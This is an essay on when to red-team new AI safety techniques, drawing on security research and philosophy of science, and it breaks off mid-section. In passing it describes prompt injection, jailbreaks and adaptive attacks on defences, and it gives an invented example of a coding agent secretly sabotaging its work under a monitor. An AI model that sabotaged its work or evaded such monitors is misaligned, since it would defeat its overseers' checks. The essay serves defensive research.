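# When to subject new AI alignment and safety techniques to adversarial testing

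## What adversarial testing of a safety technique is, and the two timing errors

A safety technique is a method for making an AI system behave safely or for showing whether it does. Examples include training methods, filters and tools for reading a model's internal workings. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a search for cases where such a technique fails, rather than a measurement of how well it works on ordinary cases.

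Techniques tend to do badly under this kind of search. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

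That record is a good reason to attack new techniques hard, but it is less useful for deciding when to do so. A method in its first weeks is easy to break for reasons that have little to do with whether its underlying idea is sound. But if nobody attacks a method until people depend on it, it can fail when failure does the most harm.

### Techniques and models

Safety techniques vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards into methods for developing safer models, monitoring and control once a model is in use, and tools for tracking models and their output in the wider world. The second group includes content filters, as well as sandboxes, which keep an AI agent from acting directly on anything outside them. The third includes watermarks that mark text as machine-made. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a different kind of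 technique. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes its purpose as supplying evidence about whether a system is trustworthy.

Different techniques therefore fail in different ways. A filter fails when a harmful answer gets past it. Filtering leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so anyone who gets past the filter has access to the model as it was before. An interpretability tool fails when it gives a wrong reading and somebody believes it, which is harder to notice.

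Testing a technique also differs from testing one model or product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had examined more than 100 products by October 2024. A typical question for such a team is whether a scammer could send an email with hidden instructions that make an email assistant show its user a malicious link. The answer concerns that assistant, and the product team then works on a remedy.

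A technique comes with a more general claim, that adding it to a model, often one nobody has built yet, will prevent some kind of harm. To check that claim, testers need to compare the same model with and without the technique, preferably for several models, because a model may resist an attack because of its original training. A technique that does well on a model alone may still fail in a product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on the model alone may not carry over to the finished system, and that testers who ignore the databases, input filters and other software around the model will miss important weaknesses.

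### Where the term comes from

Adversarial testing is older than the name "red teaming". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. Micah Zenko, however, said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch of his book *Red Team* that "red" meant the Soviet Red Army. The earliest public use of the term he had found was in a 1963 column about a game in Robert McNamara's Pentagon, where a "red team" of devil's advocates reasoned backwards from the end result of a decision about buying a bomber.

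The US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems in the 1980s, and the computer security field adopted the practice. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI outside military and security circles knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, hackers at the DEF CON conference took part in what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

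The term "red-teaming" has broadened over time. A reviewer of Zenko's book for NDU Press (2017) wrote that it most commonly means looking at a problem from an adversary's point of view, and that Zenko's own definition was broader. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used the term more broadly still in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), to cover stand-in adversaries, devil's advocates and panels of independent advisers. In the effective altruism movement, according to an entry on the EA Forum, it means looking for errors in popular or prestigious views. Two people can therefore agree that a new safety technique "needs red-teaming" while one means an essay and the other means a month of attacks on working code.

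### Four kinds of criticism

An argued objection gives a reason to expect a technique to fail. For example, if someone proposes that one AI model should check another's work, a critic might reply that two models trained on the same data may share blind spots. The critic needs only a description of the proposal to make this objection. It may be decisive, or it may describe a difficulty that the builders would have solved in a month.

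A benchmark score measures how a technique does on a standard set of cases. It can only cover harms that have already been defined, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming is not benchmarking. Benchmarks also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

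Let f be the model, x an input, y the right answer and L the penalty for a wrong one. A benchmark estimates the average penalty, E[L(f(x), y)]. An adversarial test aims to estimate the average worst-case penalty, E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is over every altered input x′ that an attacker could substitute for x. A few hundred samples give a fair estimate of the average penalty. The maximum usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so testers approximate it with the best attack they have, though a better one may always turn up.

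Testing against a fixed set of known attacks is an intermediate step between running a benchmark and facing a real opponent. Nasr and colleagues complain that many developers reuse published lists of jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals) or prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). Those prompts worked on earlier models. A defence can stop all of them and still fail against a new attack by someone who has read how the defence works.

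That fresh attempt is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the defence's stated threat model. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

Attacks tailored to a defence can succeed far more often than standard ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard suite of attacks on a defence for image classifiers succeeded at most 52% of the time on one common set of images, while an attack tailored to that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

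An adaptive attack needs a finished specification to target, and if the developers then change the defence, the attackers must account for the new version. An adaptive test of a half-built method therefore produces a result about a version that may no longer exist a month later.

### Who does the testing, and what they can see

Authors see every version of their technique, including those that never worked, but they also have the most to lose if it fails. Carlini and colleagues ask authors who have built a defence to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. Zenko was less hopeful about self-testing. "You can't grade your own homework," he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience.

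Colleagues in the same organisation can read drafts and run unpublished code, so they can find a flaw before it becomes embarrassing. But they are also subject to social pressure. The Defense Science Board says the typical causes of red team failure include losing independence to the bureaucracy and trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear.

Outside teams mostly have to wait for publication. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the testers read each defence paper for reasons the method might still be vulnerable, then studied its source code, which every defence team had published or supplied on request. Members of the public usually see only their own inputs and the system's outputs. They can still be effective attackers in large numbers, and Nasr and colleagues used an online contest with more than 500 participants as one method of attack.

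Security researchers distinguish levels of this access. With white-box access, a tester has the model's parameters and can watch its internal states. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with the model's numerical scores. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with full access. A defence that survives this should also survive attackers with less access, but one that survives a weaker attacker may not survive a stronger one. Attackers may well learn how a defence works even if its owners guard the design carefully.

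Restricting a red team's access can still be useful. One red team at the US Missile Defense Agency consisted entirely of British citizens, who had no contact with the American programme and worked from foreign and unclassified US sources to find out how much an outsider could learn.

### Four stages, and what a failure means at each

A technique passes through roughly four stages of maturity, and each gives critics something different to work with.

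| Stage | What exists | What critics can bring | What is hard to tell after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal on paper | A description and a claim | Argued objections | Whether the critic has hit the idea or only one reading of it |
| Prototype | Rough code, often on a small model | Benchmarks, known attacks, a first adaptive attack | Whether better engineering would have held |
| Published method | A fixed specification, results, usually code | Adaptive attacks by outsiders | Whether another version of the idea would survive |
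| Deployed safeguard | A working part of a product with real users | Attacks on the whole system, and actual misuse | Whether the fault lies in the technique or in the system around it |

A technique can fail a test for three reasons. The idea may be wrong, in which case no amount of work will fix it. The implementation may be weak, or the test may have been unfair.

A fair test judges a defence by what its builders claimed. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's own threat model. If the builders claim to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size, a larger change may teach something useful, but it does not refute the claim. Similarly, if the builders of a filter claim that it stops users from extracting weapon recipes, the filter has not failed when a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter. That does not settle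 whether anyone should have relied on the filter. A proposal with no threat model is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute, so a critic can reasonably ask for one before the technique is built.

Tests can also have bugs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* warns of this for adaptive evaluations and recommends saving the successful attack inputs to disk and checking them against the original defence with a separate program.

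Even a fair and correct attack on a published method does not show that the underlying techniques cannot work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined whether each paper's original evaluation was adequate. It allowed that some version of the same techniques might still improve robustness, though anyone claiming so would need a strong adaptive evaluation to support the claim.

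The standard changes again after deployment, because a safeguard seldom works alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that all current techniques have flaws and that several in layers protect much better than one. A filter that determined attackers can beat may still be worth keeping as one of several layers, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

### False rejection and false acceptance

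Bad timing can cause a false rejection, in which people drop a technique that would have worked with further development, or a false acceptance, in which they rely on a technique that does not work. The Defense Science Board described both dangers. It said that managers too often call in red teams only after major problems have arisen or too much money has been spent, but that if the teams come in too early and too heavily, "promising ideas may be prejudged as failures."

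The board's evidence is lopsided, however. Its two historical cases of unsuccessful red-teaming, the Japanese war games before Pearl Harbor and Midway, both concern plans that met too little challenge. At the Midway games, the presiding admiral set aside umpires' rulings that hurt his own side. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank and got a vague answer, and in the battle they did appear. The board offers no comparable case of a good idea abandoned because of early criticism. That may mean such cases are rare, but it may equally mean they are hard to see, since nobody learns what a dropped idea would have become.

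The timing of a test trades one error for the other, as an invented example shows. A laboratory has ten designs for a monitor, a second model that watches a coding agent and raises an alarm if the agent secretly sabotages its work. Four designs would succeed after a year of development and six never would, but nobody knows which. Suppose the laboratory attacks all ten in month two and drops whatever breaks. The prototypes are so crude that nine break, including three of the good ones, so the laboratory makes three false rejections and no false acceptances.

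Suppose instead that the laboratory waits until month twelve, when the good designs have matured, and the attack picks out the right four. It wrongly rejects no designs, but in month six it had already given its agents more freedom because it trusted the three monitors with the best benchmark scores. Two of those monitors did not work, and the laboratory relied on them for half a year.

Each loss resulted from a decision by the laboratory as well as the date of the test. The laboratory treated a broken prototype in the early test as a final verdict, and it had started to depend on the monitors before the late test ran. Pursuit and reliance are separate decisions, a distinction that philosophers of science first drew for theories. A laboratory pursues a technique when it works on it because it looks promising, without yet believing in it or using it. It relies on the technique when it lets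 a decision, such as deploying a model, depend on the technique working.

Researchers can reasonably keep pursuing a technique despite many poor results. For example, a researcher may keep working on a monitor that failed last week if she thinks she knows why it failed. Relying on the monitor requires much stronger evidence, and this higher standard applies as soon as someone cites the monitor as a reason to let an agent act freely, whatever stage the code has reached.

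## Whether young ideas deserve protection: arguments from philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1930s about how long scientists should keep working on a theory that the evidence seems to contradict. Several successful theories, including Newton's, began with known errors, so scientists who dropped every theory at its first failure would have abandoned some of their best work. A safety technique that breaks under attack in its second month may deserve the same patience. But philosophers disagreed about how much patience a theory deserves and what it should be protected from.

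### Popper and Kuhn on stubbornness

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to propose bold theories, state in advance which results would make them give a theory up, and then look for those results. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who admired Popper, spent much of his career trying to repair Popper's theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos wrote that virtue, on Popper's view, lies in being ruthless in eliminating errors rather than cautious in avoiding them.

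Popper saw a use for dogmatism. In a 1940 footnote that Lakatos quotes, he wrote that without some of it "we should give the theory up before we had a real opportunity" to find out its strength. Discovering what a theory implies takes work, and someone who abandons it at the first contradiction does not know what she has given up. Lakatos thought Popper made this concession reluctantly and never fitted it into the rest of his philosophy.

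Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, gave commitment a much larger role. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that most research takes place inside a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions that researchers do not question from day to day. This lets them work out details that nobody would otherwise have the patience for. When a result does not fit, they treat it as an unsolved puzzle. Kuhn also pointed out that every theory fails to fit something, and wrote that if any misfit were a reason for rejection, "all theories ought to be rejected at all times."

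This kind of commitment mainly protects established theories. It can hinder new ones, because researchers who regard their foundations as settled have little reason to listen to someone who proposes different ones. Kuhn defended new theories with a separate argument, in passages that Šešelja and Straßer bring together in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*. A new theory has usually solved fewer problems than the old one, and if hard-headed people judged it by that measure from the start, there would be very few scientific revolutions. Its first supporters therefore have to judge it by its promise. Sometimes they have only an aesthetic sense that it is on the right track, and they must develop the theory until they can offer real arguments.

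Kuhn admitted that people who convert for aesthetic reasons alone often turn out to be wrong. He argued that a new theory needs a few people willing to work on it, but his argument in these passages doesn't require everyone else to hold back their criticism.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos wanted to keep Popper's insistence on criticism while explaining why good scientists often ignore refutations. He proposed judging research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a central idea, which he called the hard core. To get a testable prediction from the hard core, scientists have to add auxiliary assumptions, for example about where the planets start or how a telescope works. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt.

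Let C be the hard core, B the protective belt and O a predicted observation. When the prediction fails, the reasoning runs:

(C and B) implies O; not O; therefore not (C and B).

When a prediction fails, there must be an error somewhere in the research programme's core claims or its auxiliary hypotheses, but the failure does not show where. Lakatos's rule is to keep the core claims and change the auxiliary hypotheses.

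He gave the example of an imaginary planet that strays from the orbit Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian astronomer supposes that a small, unknown planet is pulling it off course, works out where that planet must be, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If he finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds none, he may doubt its instruments.

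This could go on for ever, so Lakatos needed a way to tell persistence from evasion. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and observation confirms some of the new predictions, at least now and then. The hidden planet and the dust cloud are respectable guesses because the astronomer can look for them. If he had declared the stray planet an exception to Newton's law, he would have removed the contradiction and learned nothing. A programme is degenerating if its successive versions yield no new predictions, or if the new predictions keep turning out false.

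Lakatos also explained why a refutation of an early version may be uninformative. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed sun. That model contradicted his own third law of motion, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, set them spinning and let them pull on one another before he began to compare the model closely with the facts. He already knew that his early versions were false and roughly how he would replace them, so a critic who refuted one would have told him nothing new.

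Newton protected his research programme by keeping it to himself, and published only after it had made remarkable progress. According to Lakatos, Niels Bohr would have done the same with his theory of the atom if Ernest Rutherford had not encouraged him to publish a first version that was obviously false. Both programmes succeeded, so they do not show that secrecy is necessary.

The builder of a safety technique can claim Newton's excuse only if she has a comparable plan. If she can list the current prototype's weaknesses and explain how she intends to deal with them, an attack that exploits one of them adds little, but without such a list the same attack may reveal something important.

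One of Lakatos's examples of patience comes from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew that many measurements disagreed, but he blamed impure samples. His followers spent decades improving purification methods, yet some of the weights stayed fractional. The chemist Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation, though others carried on. After 1910 Rutherford and Frederick Soddy explained the fractional weights. Many elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms that behave alike in chemical reactions but have different masses, so chemical purification does not separate them. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5, for example, is an average of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37.

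Lakatos concluded that chemists had never had a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. But he made this judgment knowing that the programme had ended well, and he did not count the programmes that took as much work and failed. He was more convincing when he said that the work would have been worth doing even if Prout had been completely wrong, because the search for pure elements was valuable in itself.

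### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought that these standards did not forbid anything. Motterlini reconstructs their argument in *For and Against Method* as an invented dialogue, with notes to the texts it paraphrases. Feyerabend argued that if it is unwise to reject a faulty new theory because it might improve, it is also unwise to reject a declining programme because it might recover. He argued that Lakatos's standards would have practical force only with a time limit after which continuing would be irrational, but any limit could end a programme that was about to recover.

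The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a dilemma in Lakatos's method. If scientists and funders act on his verdicts on research programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, which is what he criticised Popper for. If nobody has to act on the verdicts, his method is hard to distinguish from "anything goes", the slogan associated with Feyerabend.

Acting on such verdicts can go wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ formed a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these differences, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

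Lakatos replied that appraisal is different from advice. A philosopher can judge how well a programme has done so far without telling scientists what to do next. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as she publicly admits its poor record. He condemned only pretending that this choice carried no risk. Feyerabend answered that, on this principle, the police would have to praise a thief as honest if he admitted stealing.

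I think the reply would be sound for an individual researcher, even without further conditions. She is spending her own time, she may know something her critics do not, and she misleads nobody if she reports her failures.

Lakatos's position gives no help to an editor, a funder or the head of a laboratory, who must decide what to support. He seems to have noticed this gap, because he also wanted journals to refuse papers from degenerating research programmes and foundations to refuse them money. Feyerabend pointed out that this brings back, by administrative means, the prohibition Lakatos had said he was not issuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls finding a better answer on Lakatos's behalf an open problem.

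Motterlini's dialogue contains a partial solution. If past progress is a fallible guide to future progress, a community should give most, but not all, of its resources to the progressive programme. A funder can then cut support for a failing idea but leave a few people working on it, without setting a date after which the work becomes irrational. As Lakatos conceded, nobody has proved that past progress is a good guide, but it is hard to see how anyone could fund research without assuming that it is.

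However, some scientists have to be willing to keep working on a struggling programme. Lakatos observed that setbacks drive most scientists towards programmes where success comes more easily. Each of them may be choosing sensibly, but if they all leave, the programme ends regardless of its merits.

For safety techniques, the most useful part of Lakatos's reply is his condition that failures be publicly recorded. A record of failures exists only if somebody tests the technique and reports the results. A team that keeps critics away until launch has no such record, so it cannot cite Lakatos to justify protecting its technique. He argued that scientists may keep a refuted theory, but that doesn't justify preventing others from refuting it.

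### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The distinction between pursuing a technique and relying on it follows one that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in the 1970s between pursuing a theory and accepting it. For Laudan, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain why the standards differ. Accepting a theory requires evidence for it, but people often have to decide whether to pursue one before much evidence exists. They can reasonably go by an analogy or a rule of thumb that would be far too weak to justify acceptance. They can also pursue two incompatible theories at once, even though at most one can be true.

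The standards for pursuing a theory are not simply lower than those for accepting it, though. A theory may have excellent evidence but leave so little to discover that nobody has much reason to work on it.

Laudan judged whether an idea was worth pursuing by its recent rate of progress in solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that this rate depends on how many people are working on the idea. General relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when most physicists were working on other topics, and then revived with great success. Laudan considered rapid progress a sufficient reason for pursuit, not a necessary one, so the example does not refute him. But it shows that slow progress is weak evidence against an idea. If a safety technique has only two part-time researchers, its slow progress may be due mostly to the lack of staff.

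Laurie Anne Whitt proposed other signs of promise in the 1990s, chiefly empirical fertility and conceptual viability. Roughly, an idea should open up new things to investigate, and its conceptual difficulties should look manageable. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer look for potential coherence. They accept that a young theory may contain contradictions and leave a great deal unexplained, but it should already explain something significant and connect to other knowledge. It also needs a programme, meaning some method researchers can use to work towards solving its known problems.

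Much disagreement about whether an idea "deserves" work arises because people don't specify who would do the work and why. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves a set of goals Z, where Y can be one scientist or a whole community. A doctoral student who needs results within three years may be right to avoid a technique that a large laboratory should fund.

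A community also has to choose a combination of projects. In one of their examples, two theories look equally promising, but one would use up the entire budget. The same money would pay for the other theory and a slightly less promising third one, and that pair may be the better choice.

Duerr and Fischer judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by comparing expected costs and benefits, an approach they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The expected benefit depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the work is to produce them. In the simplest case, work that costs c and has a probability p of producing a result worth v is worth doing if pv is greater than c. Work that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be a good choice if c is small or v is very large.

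A negative result can be valuable. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they confirmed the particle or ruled it out.

Duerr and Fischer do not ask researchers to put numbers on these quantities, which is seldom possible. They measure benefits by the virtues a theory may turn out to have, such as explanatory power and coherence. The main drawback of pursuing a theory is the effort involved, which tends to be lower if the theory is simple or familiar. Competent, impartial judges then weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, and may reasonably disagree. Anyone who applies this account to safety techniques will have to change the list of virtues, because a filter can be useful without explaining anything.

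### Continental drift

The reception of continental drift shows what can happen when scientists treat a theory they do not accept as one that nobody should pursue. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and later moved apart. By the mid-1920s, when his book appeared in English, he had considerable evidence. The coastlines of Africa and South America matched, as did rock formations on either side of the Atlantic. Geologists had found fossils of the same land animals and plants on continents now separated by ocean, and traces of ancient ice sheets in regions that are now warm. Many opponents explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, although continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor.

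Geologists had good reasons not to accept Wegener's theory of continental drift. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving by metres a year, when it actually moves by centimetres.

They had much weaker reasons for dismissing further work on it. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactive decay drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these currents could carry continents. In the early 1930s the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz concluded from expeditions with the American geologists Richard Field and Harry Hess that convection currents must occur in the Earth. The theory's worst problem now had a possible solution, and researchers had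 ways to investigate it.

Many American geologists were unwilling to give drift even this much credit. Most American speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York were hostile to it. One of the contributors, Bailey Willis of Stanford, was still complaining in 1944 that further discussion of drift only cluttered the literature.

Šešelja and Straßer distinguish between whether a scientist should work on a theory herself and whether it would be good for science if somebody did. Willis had every right to spend his own time on other things. His mistake was to lack epistemic tolerance, a willingness to treat a rival's work as worth doing while disagreeing with its conclusions. The philosopher Hasok Chang defends such tolerance on the grounds that nobody knows which line of inquiry will succeed, so a community should keep several open.

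The harm done by this intolerance is hard to estimate. Most geologists accepted that continents move only in the second half of the 1960s, but it would be unfair to blame the sceptics for the whole forty-year delay. The decisive evidence came from surveys of the sea floor, which depended on instruments that became widely available only after the Second World War. Work on drift also continued elsewhere. Alexander du Toit kept gathering evidence in South Africa, and in the 1950s British physicists revived the question by studying the magnetism of old rocks. The clearest loss is that few people followed up Holmes's idea for about thirty years, though nobody can say what more work on it would have achieved.

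Some scholars have defended the sceptics of continental drift. The philosopher Henry Frankel argued that their response was rational, because the theory faced serious unsolved problems and had no striking confirmed prediction until the 1960s. The historian Naomi Oreskes attributed American resistance largely to standards of method. American geologists expected a scientist to weigh several hypotheses against one another, and Wegener seemed to them to be advocating one.

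These accounts explain why a careful geologist might have declined to accept drift, but they do much less to justify discouraging others from studying it. Šešelja and Erik Weber similarly concluded in 2012 that it had been rational to pursue drift and not rational to dismiss it as unworthy of pursuit.

### From theories to safety techniques

The case for being lenient about which ideas to pursue carries over fairly well to AI safety techniques. Šešelja and colleagues apply the idea of pursuit to technologies as well as theories, and they distinguish whether a technology is worth pursuing from whether to accept it. A prototype filter that lets 40% of attacks through may therefore still deserve work, though nobody should depend on it.

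Patience is riskier with a safety technique than with a theory, however. A defence, unlike a theory of planetary motion, has attackers who search for its gaps, and a single failure of the kind that a physicist could set aside for years may be all they need. Scientists also had more time. By Lakatos's account, about a century passed before they generally recognised Kepler's ellipses as crucial evidence for Newton against Descartes, whereas a laboratory that plans to release a model in the spring has to decide by then whether its safeguards are good enough. These are reasons not to depend on a weak technique yet, but they don't justify abandoning work on it.

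A technique can be worth developing at a much lower chance of success than would justify relying on it. Suppose a monitor would cost 10 units to develop and would be worth 100 if it worked. Developing it is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%. Now suppose the laboratory has built the monitor and must decide whether to rely on it. Doing so brings a benefit b if the monitor works and a harm h if it fails. If the probability that it works is q, relying on it is worthwhile only if qb > (1 − q)h, or q > h/(b + h). With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, q must be about 99%. These numbers are invented, but the gap will be large whenever a failure in use would do far more damage than a wasted research project.

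None of the philosophers' arguments closes this gap. Some strengths and weaknesses of a technique appear only in real use, so Popper's point about discovering a theory's strength is a reason to run a trial in which failure would do little harm and other safeguards are in place. A laboratory running such a trial is not yet relying on the technique. The commitment Kuhn describes would be dangerous here. Researchers inside a paradigm tend to blame themselves before they blame the theory, and a company with the same attitude to its filter might dismiss each successful attack as an operator's mistake.

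Lakatos held that scientists should not eliminate a refuted theory until they have a better one. This makes sense if they would otherwise have no theory to work with, but a laboratory with no adequate safeguard can delay the release or restrict what the model can do. Šešelja and Straßer remark that the best available theory may only be the best of several poor ones, and therefore not good enough to accept. The best available safeguard may likewise not be good enough to accept.

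Lakatos did describe one situation in which scientists rely on theories they have hardly tested. To test one theory, they have to take others for granted, often theories about their instruments, and these may be shakier than the theory under test. Galileo observed the moons of Jupiter through a telescope when virtually no optical theory supported what he saw. Research would be impossible without this kind of risk, and scientists can usually correct the resulting errors, although it may take a long time. For most of a century, chemists tested Prout's claim on the false assumption that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. A laboratory that uses an unproven interpretability tool to judge a new training method runs a similar risk. If the tool's readings are wrong, the laboratory may unknowingly drop a good method or keep a bad one.

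## What experiments and simulations show about early criticism

Prout's and Wegener's ideas both turned out to be largely right, so their histories cannot show how often early criticism destroys a good idea. Experiments can give better evidence because researchers can vary how much criticism people face and compare the results. Psychologists have done this with small groups, mostly of students, and philosophers have simulated whole communities of scientists.

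### The claim that new ideas need shelter

On LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI alignment, some members call a thought a "butterfly idea" if it is too fragile for vigorous argument. They use the label to ask listeners to help develop the idea, which listeners can do without implying that they agree with it or will act on it. These members reason that very few new ideas can withstand hard criticism, and that most will be abandoned before they become useful unless they are protected from it at first.

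A related proposal divides a conversation into two modes. In the first, people only add ideas, and nobody may object that an idea is inefficient or that a government would never do it. Once they have a collection of ideas, they announce a switch to the second mode and look for problems, which they try to solve in the next round of adding ideas.

A LessWrong post, *The direction I'd like to see LW moving in as a community*, argues that early criticism might do lasting damage. New ideas are easier to criticise because nobody has done much work on their wording, evidence or mechanics, and criticism discourages new thinkers more than established ones, so the ideas that survive will tend to belong to people who don't listen to criticism. The post recommends asking for clarification, examples and predictions, and focusing on the parts that seem right but vague. A reader replied that this would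 also let in crackpots, and suggested that authors state how certain they are and that readers adjust their criticism accordingly.

The arguments for sheltering new ideas from early criticism rest on personal experience, not trials. In one supporter's example, a friend proposed something that would have required costly action. The supporter stopped arguing and talked it through, but a week later all the original objections had proved correct. The supporter had learned a lot about the friend, but holding back criticism had not uncovered a good idea. Others in the field complain that they cannot get anyone to criticise their proposals in detail.

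The case for sheltering new ideas from early criticism combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that criticism, or the fear of it, stops people from producing ideas. The second is that it makes them drop good ideas they have already produced.

### Brainstorming and the fear of judgment

Brainstorming is the best-known attempt to protect ideas from criticism. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised it in the 1950s. He told groups not to criticise, to produce as many ideas as possible, the wilder the better, and to combine and improve one another's suggestions. He claimed that under these rules the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

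Psychologists test this claim by comparing real groups with "nominal" ones, which they create by pooling the ideas of people who worked alone and counting duplicates once. In a 1958 experiment by Taylor, Berry and Block, the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the four that found no difference all used groups of two. A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas found the same pattern, and a later review, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, reports that real groups also produce fewer good ideas.

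Brainstorming groups do badly despite a rule against criticism, possibly because people still worry about what the others are silently thinking. Diehl and Stroebe tested this explanation by asking 36 psychology students, each alone in a room, to suggest ideas aloud for 15 minutes on each of two topics. They told some students that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating them, and others that psychology classes would see the video. Students in both conditions averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students who had heard nothing about evaluation.

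That 45% drop is the best experimental support for the idea that fear of judgment makes people less productive. But Maginn and Harris found no significant effect with a similar mirror procedure in 1980.

Diehl and Stroebe then varied the threat of evaluation for 64 students, some working alone and some in groups of four. The threat mattered only when students expected to be assessed individually. Among those working alone, it reduced the pooled output of four people from 102 ideas to 66 if they expected individual assessment, but only from 82 to 78 if they expected the experimenters to assess the pooled list. A reviewer might therefore inhibit a research team less by commenting on its list of ideas than by grading each member's contribution. These averages are rough because each condition had only two groups.

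Their last experiment pointed to a more mundane reason why groups performed poorly. Sixty students worked in sets of four, and in three of the five conditions they sat in separate rooms with lights that showed who was speaking.

| Condition | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear one another | 46 |
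| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone in the ordinary way | 106 |

Students who had to take turns produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time. This was true even when they could not hear one another, so fear of their groupmates' judgment could not explain it. Lack of time did not explain it either, because talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later simulated these delays for people working alone at computers to test whether waiting interferes with thinking (*Production blocking and idea generation*). *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, identifies turn-taking as the major cause of the loss.

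These results support part of the two-mode proposal, but for a different reason than its supporters give. A team that wants many ideas should let its members write them down separately before they meet, because waiting for a turn to speak reduces the number of ideas even when nobody is criticising.

### Groups told to criticise

Those brainstorming experiments used Osborn's rules, which ban criticism, so they could not show what happens when people criticise one another openly. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues compared banning criticism with encouraging it. They gave 52 groups of five women in Berkeley and 39 groups of five students in Paris twenty minutes to think of ways to reduce local traffic congestion. One member of each group wrote down the ideas and took no part in the discussion.

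The experimenters asked every group for as many good solutions as possible. Some groups received no other instructions. The experimenters told the rest that the best way to find good solutions is to come up with many, and that they should say whatever came to mind. They also told some of these groups not to criticise one another's ideas, and the others to debate and even criticise them.

| Instruction | Ideas per group, US | Ideas per group, France | Both countries | Total output per person |
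|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19.8 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 5.79 |
| Do not criticise | 23.7 | 18.3 | 21.2 | 6.85 |
| Debate and criticise | 24.8 | 21.0 | 23.1 | 7.44 |

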